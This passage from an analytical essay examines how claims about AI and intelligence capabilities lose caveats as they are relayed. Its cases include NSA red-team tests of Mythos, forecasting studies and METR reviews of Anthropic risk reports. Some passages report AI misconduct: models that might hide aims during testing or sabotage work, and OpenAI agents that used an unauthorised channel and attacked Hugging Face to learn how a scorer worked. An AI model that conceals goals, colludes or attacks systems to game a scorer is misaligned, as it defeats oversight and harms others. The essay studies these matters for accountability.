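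The market was clearly more accurate than the reports. Of 24 events that the reports seemed to rate at around 70 per cent, only 8 happened. Of 22 that they seemed to rate at around 50 per cent, only 2 did.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and doubted that the study had measured the reports' accuracy. The readers had stated their own forecasts just before estimating what each report implied, and the two sets of numbers were strongly related. Readers who forecast poorly also attributed poor forecasts to the reports. The readers' own forecasts scored 0.194 on average, close to the market's 0.188, but the forecasts they attributed to the reports scored 0.252. Some of the error probably arose when readers converted the reports' prose into numbers, though the study can't show how much.

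Both sets of scores look worse when compared with the simplest possible forecast. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who answered "no chance" to every question would have scored about 0.18, roughly as well as the market. Those answers wouldn't have helped a policymaker who needed to know which 18 events to prepare for, and nobody knew the proportion beforehand. But the low proportion suggests that these reports dwelt on dramatic developments, and that most such developments don't happen.

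Reading a report didn't reliably improve readers' own forecasts. But in 37 cases a reader moved *away* from what the report implied, and the reader's forecast improved in 32 of them. Stastny and Lehner infer that the reasoning in a report can be useful even when its forecast is wrong. If so, people who hear only an agency's conclusion may miss the more useful part, because the reasoning usually stays secret. A simpler possible explanation is that few of the forecast events happened, so a reader who lowered a probability for any reason was likely to be right.

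### What "serious possibility" meant

For 83 of those 99 questions, two or more professionals read the same underlying report. On 22 of the 83, their estimates of what it implied differed by 50 percentage points or more.

Sherman Kent, whom many regard as the father of modern intelligence analysis, had discovered the problem in 1951. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls an estimate that said an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 per cent, and the man was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

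Sherman Kent drew up a table that tied five expressions to ranges of odds, similar to those American analysts use today. The table never became compulsory, partly because colleagues he called the "poets" thought it gave language a false precision. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

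Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for important things whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". He listed "could" as a synonym for "possible", but noted in a footnote that it had a second use. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean that they have the ability, or only that nobody can rule it out. Similarly, an official who says that an AI model could help somebody make a weapon may be reporting a test result or admitting that he doesn't know.

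Kent also worried that estimates would be separated from their caveats. His office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The office printed a warning in red across the tables that nobody should use them without the cautionary text.

Vague words can also mislead senior leaders. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners put the chance of success at 30 per cent. *Value of Precision* (Friedman and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

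Even a word with an agreed range throws some information away, and the Brier score gives a way to price the loss. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the score to expect is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part comes from chance and can't be avoided, and the second comes from stating the wrong number. Suppose an analyst correctly believes the chance is 22 per cent but writes "unlikely", and the reader takes the middle of that band, 32.5 per cent. This adds 0.105², or about 0.011, to the expected score, which is large for analysts whose scores average 0.074. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that forecasts of one-off political events get more accurate when people can use a finer scale.

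Rounding a probability near 0 or 100 per cent can change a policy decision even when it barely affects the error score. Turning 1 per cent into 3, the middle of "almost no chance", adds only 0.0004 to the score. In the simplest version of the calculation about the June export order, suspending the model was worthwhile if the danger was above 2 per cent. "Almost no chance" covers everything from 1 to 5 per cent, so an official who was given that phrase couldn't tell whether the danger was above that threshold.

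### Grades and competing hypotheses

Kent had a similar complaint about the letter-and-number grades for single reports. The number 3, "possibly true", is in the middle of the scale, so readers will probably take it to mean roughly even odds. But Kent used "possible" to mean that nobody could give odds. The locksmith's B3 could therefore mean that his story is about as likely as not, or that the officer has no idea how likely it is, even though the scale has a separate grade, 6, for that case.

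Graders may also disagree with one another. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises an experiment by Marcoci and colleagues, who asked people to judge intelligence reports against the American tradecraft standards. Single raters were unreliable, and a dependable assessment required a group of three or more. Grading a finished report is a bigger job than grading one tip, so the result doesn't apply directly to tips. Still, it's a reason to ask whether more than one person assigned a grade.

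Agencies also teach a technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from collecting only what supports their first guess, as many did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

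According to *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, two earlier studies found little sign of confirmation bias in British analysts. They also found that analysts may already use a more sophisticated strategy than the technique meant to reduce that bias. If these findings are right, the technique addresses a problem that many analysts don't have, and may replace better reasoning with worse.

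I would not take this as proof that the bias is rare in real work, because analysts in an experiment haven't spent a year telling their superiors that a conclusion is true, such as that the tubes were for centrifuges. But it does mean that the use of a structured technique is weak evidence that a judgment is right.

### Amateurs who beat the analysts by 30 per cent

The best-known statistic about the accuracy of intelligence is a relayed claim. In *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013, the columnist David Ignatius wrote that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages. He attributed the finding to "a participant in the project". The project, led by Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament paid for by the intelligence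 agencies' research arm.

Later accounts soon dropped the attribution. By April 2014 The Washington Times, citing NPR, was reporting that the best 1 per cent of 3,000 people had been 30 per cent more accurate than those with classified information. A prize essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute quoted Ignatius's sentence and described the result as even more impressive than the team's victory over its academic rivals.

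The study people usually cite for the claim can't have been its source, at least not in finished form. In it, Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for the government, compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. They don't know what he had seen, and they admit that imprecise wording on their own website added to the confusion.

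Goldstein found that the project's best method had 34.7 per cent less error than the analysts' prediction market, a gap slightly larger than the 30 per cent figure. That method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers, not only from the few dozen top performers the project called "superforecasters". It gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 100 per cent. The analysts' forecasts came from a market that apparently had rather little trading.

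The study partly compares two ways of combining forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb, separates them as far as the data allow.

| How the project combined its volunteers' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Its best weighted pool | 34.7% less error |
| A prediction market | About the same |
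| A simple average | Notably worse |

When both sides used a market, the amateurs' advantage mostly disappeared. Nobody has published results from pooling the analysts' forecasts by the better method, but the reviewers expect that this would close much of the gap, and I find that convincing. Other differences also complicate the comparison. The volunteers received gift cards, and some analysts may have been forecasting outside their expertise, such as a Horn of Africa specialist forecasting the price of the rouble.

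The claim's reference to superforecasters may come from a second statistic. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the project beat the analysts' market "by 25 or 30 percent", and that superforecasters beat the project's *own* market by about the same margin. Merging the two statistics would produce roughly what Ignatius printed.

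This evidence doesn't show that secret information is useless, although many people read the column that way. Testing that would require giving similar analysts the same questions with and without the secret files. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment concedes in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that crowd forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, for example when politicians decide on the basis of classified data. The same limit applies to forecasts about secret tests of AI models.

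The opposite error is probably more common. In a comment on Arb's review, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on government forecasting cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better. An official may therefore gain some credibility just by saying that the evidence is classified.

### Forecasts about AI

A forecaster's good record on wars and elections may not carry over to AI. Arb's reviewers think knowledge of machine learning could matter more in forecasting AI, because a forecaster needs to understand how models improve. But they give only a 40 per cent chance that relying more on specialists who like forecasting would be better.

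The cases already described include both an overestimate and an underestimate of AI capability. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, outside forecasters expected far more beginners to finish the biology tasks than did. Anyone who had extended the trend in hacking benchmarks, however, would have expected Mythos Preview's results about seven months too late. The same person could easily make both errors, because the first concerns what people achieve with a model's help and the second concerns what a model achieves alone.

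Official forecasts about AI are often impossible to score. Almost six months after the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI could sharply change the threat from cyberattacks within months, nobody can say whether the warning was right, because "could" allows for no change and the agencies didn't say how to measure a sharp one. A scorable forecast would be something like "there is a 70 per cent chance that reported break-ins at large companies will double by June 2027".

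### Claims that nobody scores

The Canadian studies covered forecasts, and most capability claims aren't forecasts. A claim that Iraq has mobile weapons factories, or that a model broke into a network, is already true or false when it is made. Mandel and Barnes first collected 3,881 judgments, then excluded a quarter because they explained events instead of predicting them, and another 15 per cent because they depended on some condition. This unusually thorough study therefore provides little direct evidence of how well analysts judge what a rival can do now.

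An election forecast can also be checked on election night, whereas someone has to investigate whether a capability claim was true. That took thirteen years in the Sverdlovsk case and required an invasion in the Iraq case. Outsiders won't be able to check Senator Warner's statement unless the records of the NSA's test are released, and even then they will have to debate what he meant by "almost all".

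The claims that officials publicize can also be much less reliable than analysts' judgments overall. Suppose analysts investigate 1,000 suspicions that a rival has some alarming new capability, and 20 of the suspicions are true. If the analysts have a 95 per cent chance of judging each suspicion correctly, whether it is true or false, then on average they will confirm 19 of the 20 real capabilities and wrongly confirm 49 of the 980 that don't exist. They will be right about 950 of the 1,000 suspicions, but only 19 of their 68 confirmed reports, or 28 per cent, will be correct. An official who wants a striking example will choose from those 68.

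Well-calibrated analysts would avoid this by giving each of those alarms a probability of about 28 per cent. Some evidence suggests they might manage it, since the Canadian analysts were no less accurate on their key judgments and, if anything, too cautious on important ones. But analysts chose those key judgments to inform a policymaker, not to win an argument at a hearing, and stating a probability helps only if whoever repeats the claim includes it.

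## Which details change the reading of a claim

Nobody tracks whether officials' claims about AI capabilities turn out to be right, so a reader can rarely check a speaker's record. Asking which missing fact would most change the claim's meaning is more practical. In the cases so far, that fact could usually be stated briefly, and often someone in the relay chain already knew it.

The table counts steps from the person who made the observation, at zero, to the person who made the claim in public.

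| Claim | Steps | Missing detail | What it proved to be | Effect of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos "broke into almost all" classified systems, 2026 | 2 | Whether testers began inside and whether they used the flaws | A red-team exercise that found flaws within hours; the rest is secret | A stranger's attack becomes an insider's |
| A bypass of Fable 5 threatened national security, 2026 | At least 1 | What other models could do | Weaker models could do the same, in Anthropic's tests | The order prevented much less harm |
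| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious unknown flaws, 2026 | 0 | How often reviewers agreed that a flaw was serious | Thousands of real flaws, fewer of them serious | A modest reduction |
| AI did 80–90% of a hacking campaign, 2025 | 0 | The unit of the percentage | Unresolved | The share could be far lower, or about right |
| DeepSeek trained a model on banned chips, 2026 | Unknown | How the government knew | Unresolved | Unknown |
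| A chatbot gave the recipe for a pandemic's ingredients, 2023 | 0 | How far the same people would have got without it | Unresolved for experts; no clear gain for beginners in a later trial | Evidence about AI becomes evidence about DNA sales |
| The Soviet Union would have 140–200 missiles ready by mid-1961 | Nobody had observed them | A count of launch sites | 10–25 launchers | The missile gap disappears |
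| Iraq could deploy chemical weapons within 45 minutes, 2002 | At least 4 | The kind of munition | Iraq had no such stocks | A threat to distant bases becomes a threat to nearby troops |
| Iraq had mobile germ factories, 2003 | At least 4 | Doubts about the main source | False | Little is left |
| Yellow rain was a Soviet-supplied poison, 1981 | At least 1 | What the spots contained | Bee droppings | Almost nothing is left |
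| Anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, 1980 | At least 1 | Where the victims had been | Correct | A suspicion becomes nearly certain |

The number of times a claim has been relayed is a poor guide to its accuracy. Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90 per cent on its own observations, but did not say what unit the percentage referred to.

It matters more whether anybody had the missing detail at the time. British analysts believed that the 45-minute claim referred to battlefield munitions, and CIA officers had heard the doubts about Curveball, so a fuller statement would have been enough to supply those details. But nobody in Washington could count Soviet launch sites in early 1960, so an official could at most have admitted that the estimate came from assumptions about factories.

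Nearly all of the sources had an interest in being believed, but that interest is a poor predictor of which claims were wrong. The United States accused the Soviet Union over both yellow rain and Sverdlovsk, and was right only about Sverdlovsk.

The cases differ more in whether outsiders could test the claim. They could take yellow spots to a laboratory, and anyone with Amazon's report could have tried its method on other models, probably within days. Nobody outside the government can repeat the NSA's test, though an outsider could run older models on a simulated network, which would at least suggest a baseline.

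The drawbacks of delay also varied. Officials who feared the Fable bypass had a serious argument for acting at once. Warner was arguing for a change in the law, which takes months, so asking Rudd one more question would have done almost no harm. In Iraq, inspectors were already testing the claims when the invasion began, though keeping an army waiting on the border was expensive.

### A calculation on the NSA sentence

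A rough calculation shows how much one detail can matter. All the probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose that "broke into almost all of our classified systems" could have come from any of three events:

- **Outside break-in.** The model got into the systems from the public internet.
- **Exercise begun inside.** Testers started with access to an internal network, and the model got from there into most of the systems.
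- **Flaws in code only.** The model found flaws in the systems' software, and nobody used them to get in.

Before hearing Warner, a reader might give these probabilities of 5, 45 and 50 per cent. The first is low because governments keep classified networks apart from the internet. Press reports support the other two. Claw Times, a weak source, summarises a Bloomberg report from April that the NSA was using Mythos to scan complex code and comparing the model with the agency's own tools. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency was using the model to test the defences of military networks.

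The reader then needs the chance that each event would lead a senator to say what Warner said. Suppose it is 0.9 for an outside break-in, which the sentence describes accurately. For an exercise begun inside it is 0.5, because he would have to leave out the exercise. For flaws in code it is 0.3, because he would also have to mistake finding flaws for using them. Multiplying each starting probability by its chance gives

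0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.150.

These add up to 0.42, and dividing each by the total gives about 11, 54 and 36 per cent. So the sentence roughly doubles the probability of an outside break-in but leaves it unlikely.

Suppose the account also includes the words "testers began inside". The chance of hearing them might be 0.02 after an outside break-in (the account could be mistaken), 0.9 after an exercise begun inside, and 0.5 if the model only read code (somebody might describe that work the same way). Multiplying again gives probabilities of about 0.3, 73 and 27 per cent, respectively. The added words lower the probability of an outside break-in by a factor of more than thirty.

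Readers who start with different views end up closer together on that point. Each cell gives rounded percentages for an outside break-in, an exercise begun inside, and flaws in code.

| Starting view | After Warner's sentence | After "testers began inside" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 45 / 50 | 11 / 54 / 36 | 0.3 / 73 / 27 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 53 / 29 / 18 | 3 / 73 / 24 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 77 / 14 / 9 | 8 / 69 / 23 |
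| 5 / 15 / 80 | 13 / 21 / 67 | 0.5 / 36 / 64 |

Even a reader who started with a 60 per cent probability of an outside break-in should lower it to 8 per cent. The detail is much less useful for distinguishing between the other two events, and the last reader still disagrees with the rest on that question.

An official later told the Associated Press that finding the flaws quickly did not mean exploiting them as quickly. If the chance of an official saying this is 0.3 when the exercise included real break-ins and 0.8 when the model only found flaws, the first reader would now consider the two about equally likely. The most useful fact to ask for next would therefore be the number of working exploits.

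The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given a particular event. That assumption is doubtful because Warner and the officials may all have drawn on the same briefing. Allowing for this would somewhat weaken the later steps in the calculation.

### How a caveat gets lost

Suppose each person who repeats a claim has a 0.7 chance of keeping a particular caveat. After three retellings it survives with probability

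0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34,

or about a third of the time, even though everyone in the chain is fairly careful. If a claim has four such caveats and people drop them independently, all four survive only about 1 per cent of the time. In practice people often cut a whole sentence of caveats at once, so the true figure would lie somewhere between the two.

Nobody seems to have measured the 0.7 chance that a caveat survives a retelling, and it surely depends on where the caveat stands. A caveat in its own sentence is easier to cut unnoticed than one built into the claim, as in "Starting from inside the network, the model found flaws within hours." If building it in raises the chance to 0.9 per retelling, the caveat survives three retellings 73 per cent of the time.

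### A minimum disclosure

Officials could therefore attach a short, fixed list of test conditions to any capability claim they make in public. In the ten-line list below, the middle column gives the entries for the NSA's test, and the last column shows what an agency could normally publish.

| Line | The NSA's test | What an agency could publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who observed it, and who is speaking | A red team; Rudd told Warner, who told the public | Roles, not names |
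| 2. Model, version and safeguards | Mythos; version and safeguards **unknown** | All of it |
| 3. Targets and attempts | "Almost all"; total and failures **unknown** | Numbers, not the systems' names |
| 4. Starting access and information supplied | Inside, according to press accounts; information **unknown** | General terms, such as "an ordinary user's account" |
| 5. Time, and what it covers | "Hours"; starting point **unknown** | All of it |
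| 6. Human help and tools | Anthropic "teamed up" with the agencies; the rest **unknown** | Number of people and their tasks, not secret tools |
| 7. Defenders | **Unknown** | Whether they could intervene, not how they work |
| 8. Measure of success | Flaws found; exploits **unknown** | The measure, not the flaws |
| 9. Baseline | "Weeks"; for whom **unknown** | All of it |
| 10. Confidence, and who has checked | **Unknown** | All of it |

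Only the first line is close to complete. A full answer can be short enough for a senator to read aloud in half a minute, as in this invented example: "An NSA red team gave the model an ordinary user's account and the source code of 12 systems. With three people helping, it found serious flaws in 10 of them within six hours, and the team exploited two. Nobody was defending the systems. The team's usual methods take about three weeks. We have moderate confidence in this result, and nobody outside the agency has checked it."

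Such a list would also leave a record that others can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments that people and organisations sent to American agencies about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. Outsiders can look up those citations and object to them, which they could not do with what Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary by telephone.

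### What an attacker would learn

Some details would help attackers, which is a fair objection to disclosing them. An attacker would save real work with a list of the flaws, the names of the systems, a map of the network, the wording of a jailbreak or an account of how defenders detect intruders.

Most of the ten lines would be of little use to an attacker, who gains almost nothing from knowing that three people helped or that "hours" excludes a week of preparation. Describing the starting access in general terms is harmless, because every competent attacker already knows that an insider's account is useful. Warner had already revealed the most sensitive point, that the systems were weak.

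Details that are harmless individually can be harmful together. If an agency published ten such lists in a year, a foreign intelligence service might work out which departments repair their networks slowly. The agency could avoid much of this risk by giving numbers in ranges, or by waiting until it had repaired the flaws, as Anthropic does before it opens its commitments. An official who wants to use the result in an argument now can't wait, so he should either release the general terms with the claim or leave the claim out.

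### Standards for reporting AI tests

Researchers have proposed much more demanding lists for the people who run tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. It covers automated benchmarks rather than trials with people, and it grades how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself.

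| Part of STREAM | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, an example question, and which results would show that the dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, how graders scored them, and how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
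| Performance | Averages, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, and any notable disagreement |

The ten lines and STREAM both cover the model, its safeguards, the number of attempts and the baseline. STREAM has no line for defenders or starting access, because a benchmark question has neither. It also has no line for who is speaking, because it assumes the reader has the tester's own report.

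Two of its requirements would improve almost any intelligence claim. One is to state which result would have shown that the ability was absent. The CIA would have found this hard to do for Iraq's mobile factories, because it took failed searches as a sign that they were well hidden. The other is to report disagreements, which would have kept readers aware of the Energy Department's dissenting view of the aluminium tubes.

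A full STREAM report would be far too long to read out at a hearing, so it can't replace a short disclosure. But an official who had the report could fill in most of the ten lines in minutes.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists four things a claim must contain before anyone can check it: the rule it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a method of deciding. An auditor can then judge the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

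Zhao invents a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. If the approval records are complete, one email without a recorded approval contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the auditor needs an independent record showing that the list of emails is complete and must match every email to an approval. If a log for one hour is missing, the auditor can't tell whether an email from that hour was approved.

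The claim that a model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" is too vague to test as worded, even with all of the NSA's logs. It doesn't define "broke into", list the systems or give a period, and because of "almost", a single system that withstood the model wouldn't contradict it. An investigator would first have to rewrite the claim in more specific terms, and two investigators might rewrite it differently.

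Tests also support alarming claims better than reassuring ones. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that watching what a model does can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks a hidden aim, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model without one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't repeat the check or the evidence is too weak for the conclusion, and note that a fragile claim may still be true. They think that examining a model's internal workings would help, though those methods aren't yet mature enough to verify such claims on their own.

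### Studies that test old models

Published research often errs in the opposite direction and understates what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models. The study scored the models on an index of general capability and compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

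The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because only 18 per cent of the papers whose full text they examined gave one. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, but the main figure could also be too high.

About half of the abstracts made the lag worse by drawing conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without tools or extended reasoning. Its abstract says that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a regulator reads the newspaper. The claim omits the test conditions, as the NSA sentence does, but here the omission makes AI look weaker.

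They didn't repeat any of the tests, so they don't show that newer models would have succeeded. They propose a 13-item checklist that includes the model's version and settings. In their laboratory trial of beginners, Hong and colleagues did the most important part of this by putting "Mid-2025" in the title, where people who pass on the result are least likely to omit it.

### Readers who have seen the evidence

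Under STREAM's rule for details that are too dangerous to publish, the developer leaves them out, shows them to an independent third party, and publishes that party's statement. Anthropic now does something similar with METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR promised a new review if the public version changed in any way that affected its opinion.

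In August Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* (2026), whose topics include the danger that its models might pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version for METR and assessed it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

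Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. They also call their work relatively lightweight, because they relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

METR had much wider access for its second review, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help its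 competitors. The agreement did let METR disclose that the redactions existed and that they mattered.

METR's access also showed how a caveat can be dropped before a claim is made public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The numbers hardly differ, but the public wording ruled out a speedup of more than two times, which the private wording left open.

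SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. This is a strong argument against treating METR like a bank regulator, since METR can't make Anthropic do anything. But readers assessing a claim don't need METR to have that power. It helps them a lot if someone who has seen the private version reports that the public one is too confident, as METR has now done. Gyges's point about independence matters more as redactions grow, because readers then have to trust METR about more.

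A similar arrangement followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how an automated scorer worked.

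The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it for the assessment. The company gave them over a thousand complete transcripts and could redact non-public information from their findings. They focused on a single week and didn't examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or check the company's separate report. Readers can therefore rely on their findings for what the agents did that week, but not for whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller inquiries to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, but concedes that these could take weeks or months.

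Congressional committees have more power than METR, because they can demand documents and question officials under oath. The Senate Intelligence Committee eventually published the most damaging facts about the Iraq estimate, but not until sixteen months after the invasion. Committee members are also politicians. Warner was trusted to hear secret evidence, yet the misleading sentence about the NSA's test came from him. METR's reviewers write down their conclusions and the limits of their access before they publish, which a senator speaking from memory at an open hearing does not do.

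### The NSA as tester and judge

The government now plans to run many more secret tests. In early May 2026, White House officials were discussing the risks of models such as Mythos Preview with technology companies. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described the administration as rethinking its hostility to safety rules. Several companies agreed that month to let officials examine models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*). Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were fighting over who should do the testing.

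President Trump's order of 2 June largely settled that in the NSA's favour. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the scheme as follows:

1. Several agencies, including the NSA, develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
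3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The order rules out any compulsory licence. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the framework. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One pointed out that he didn't name any participating company or establish that the programme was fully running. "Access" could mean anything from using a company's ordinary service to installing a model on a secret network. The White House had told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anybody can download, so a dangerous one could reach the public without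 this test.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objects that the scheme is only partly voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over a model, but the NSA can still label it using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu similarly objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes.

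Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency. They could still notice a badly designed test, which no one outside the government can do now.

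Outsiders may be losing a source of public results. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports were right, the government would be moving towards tests that only cleared officials can read, and outsiders could not criticise them as they could CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek.

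"Covered frontier model" will then itself become a relayed claim with no test conditions attached. The NSA could publish some of those conditions without giving away the tests, just as an exam board can announce the length of an exam, the equipment allowed and how earlier candidates did while keeping the questions secret. The pass mark is harder to publish safely, because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it.
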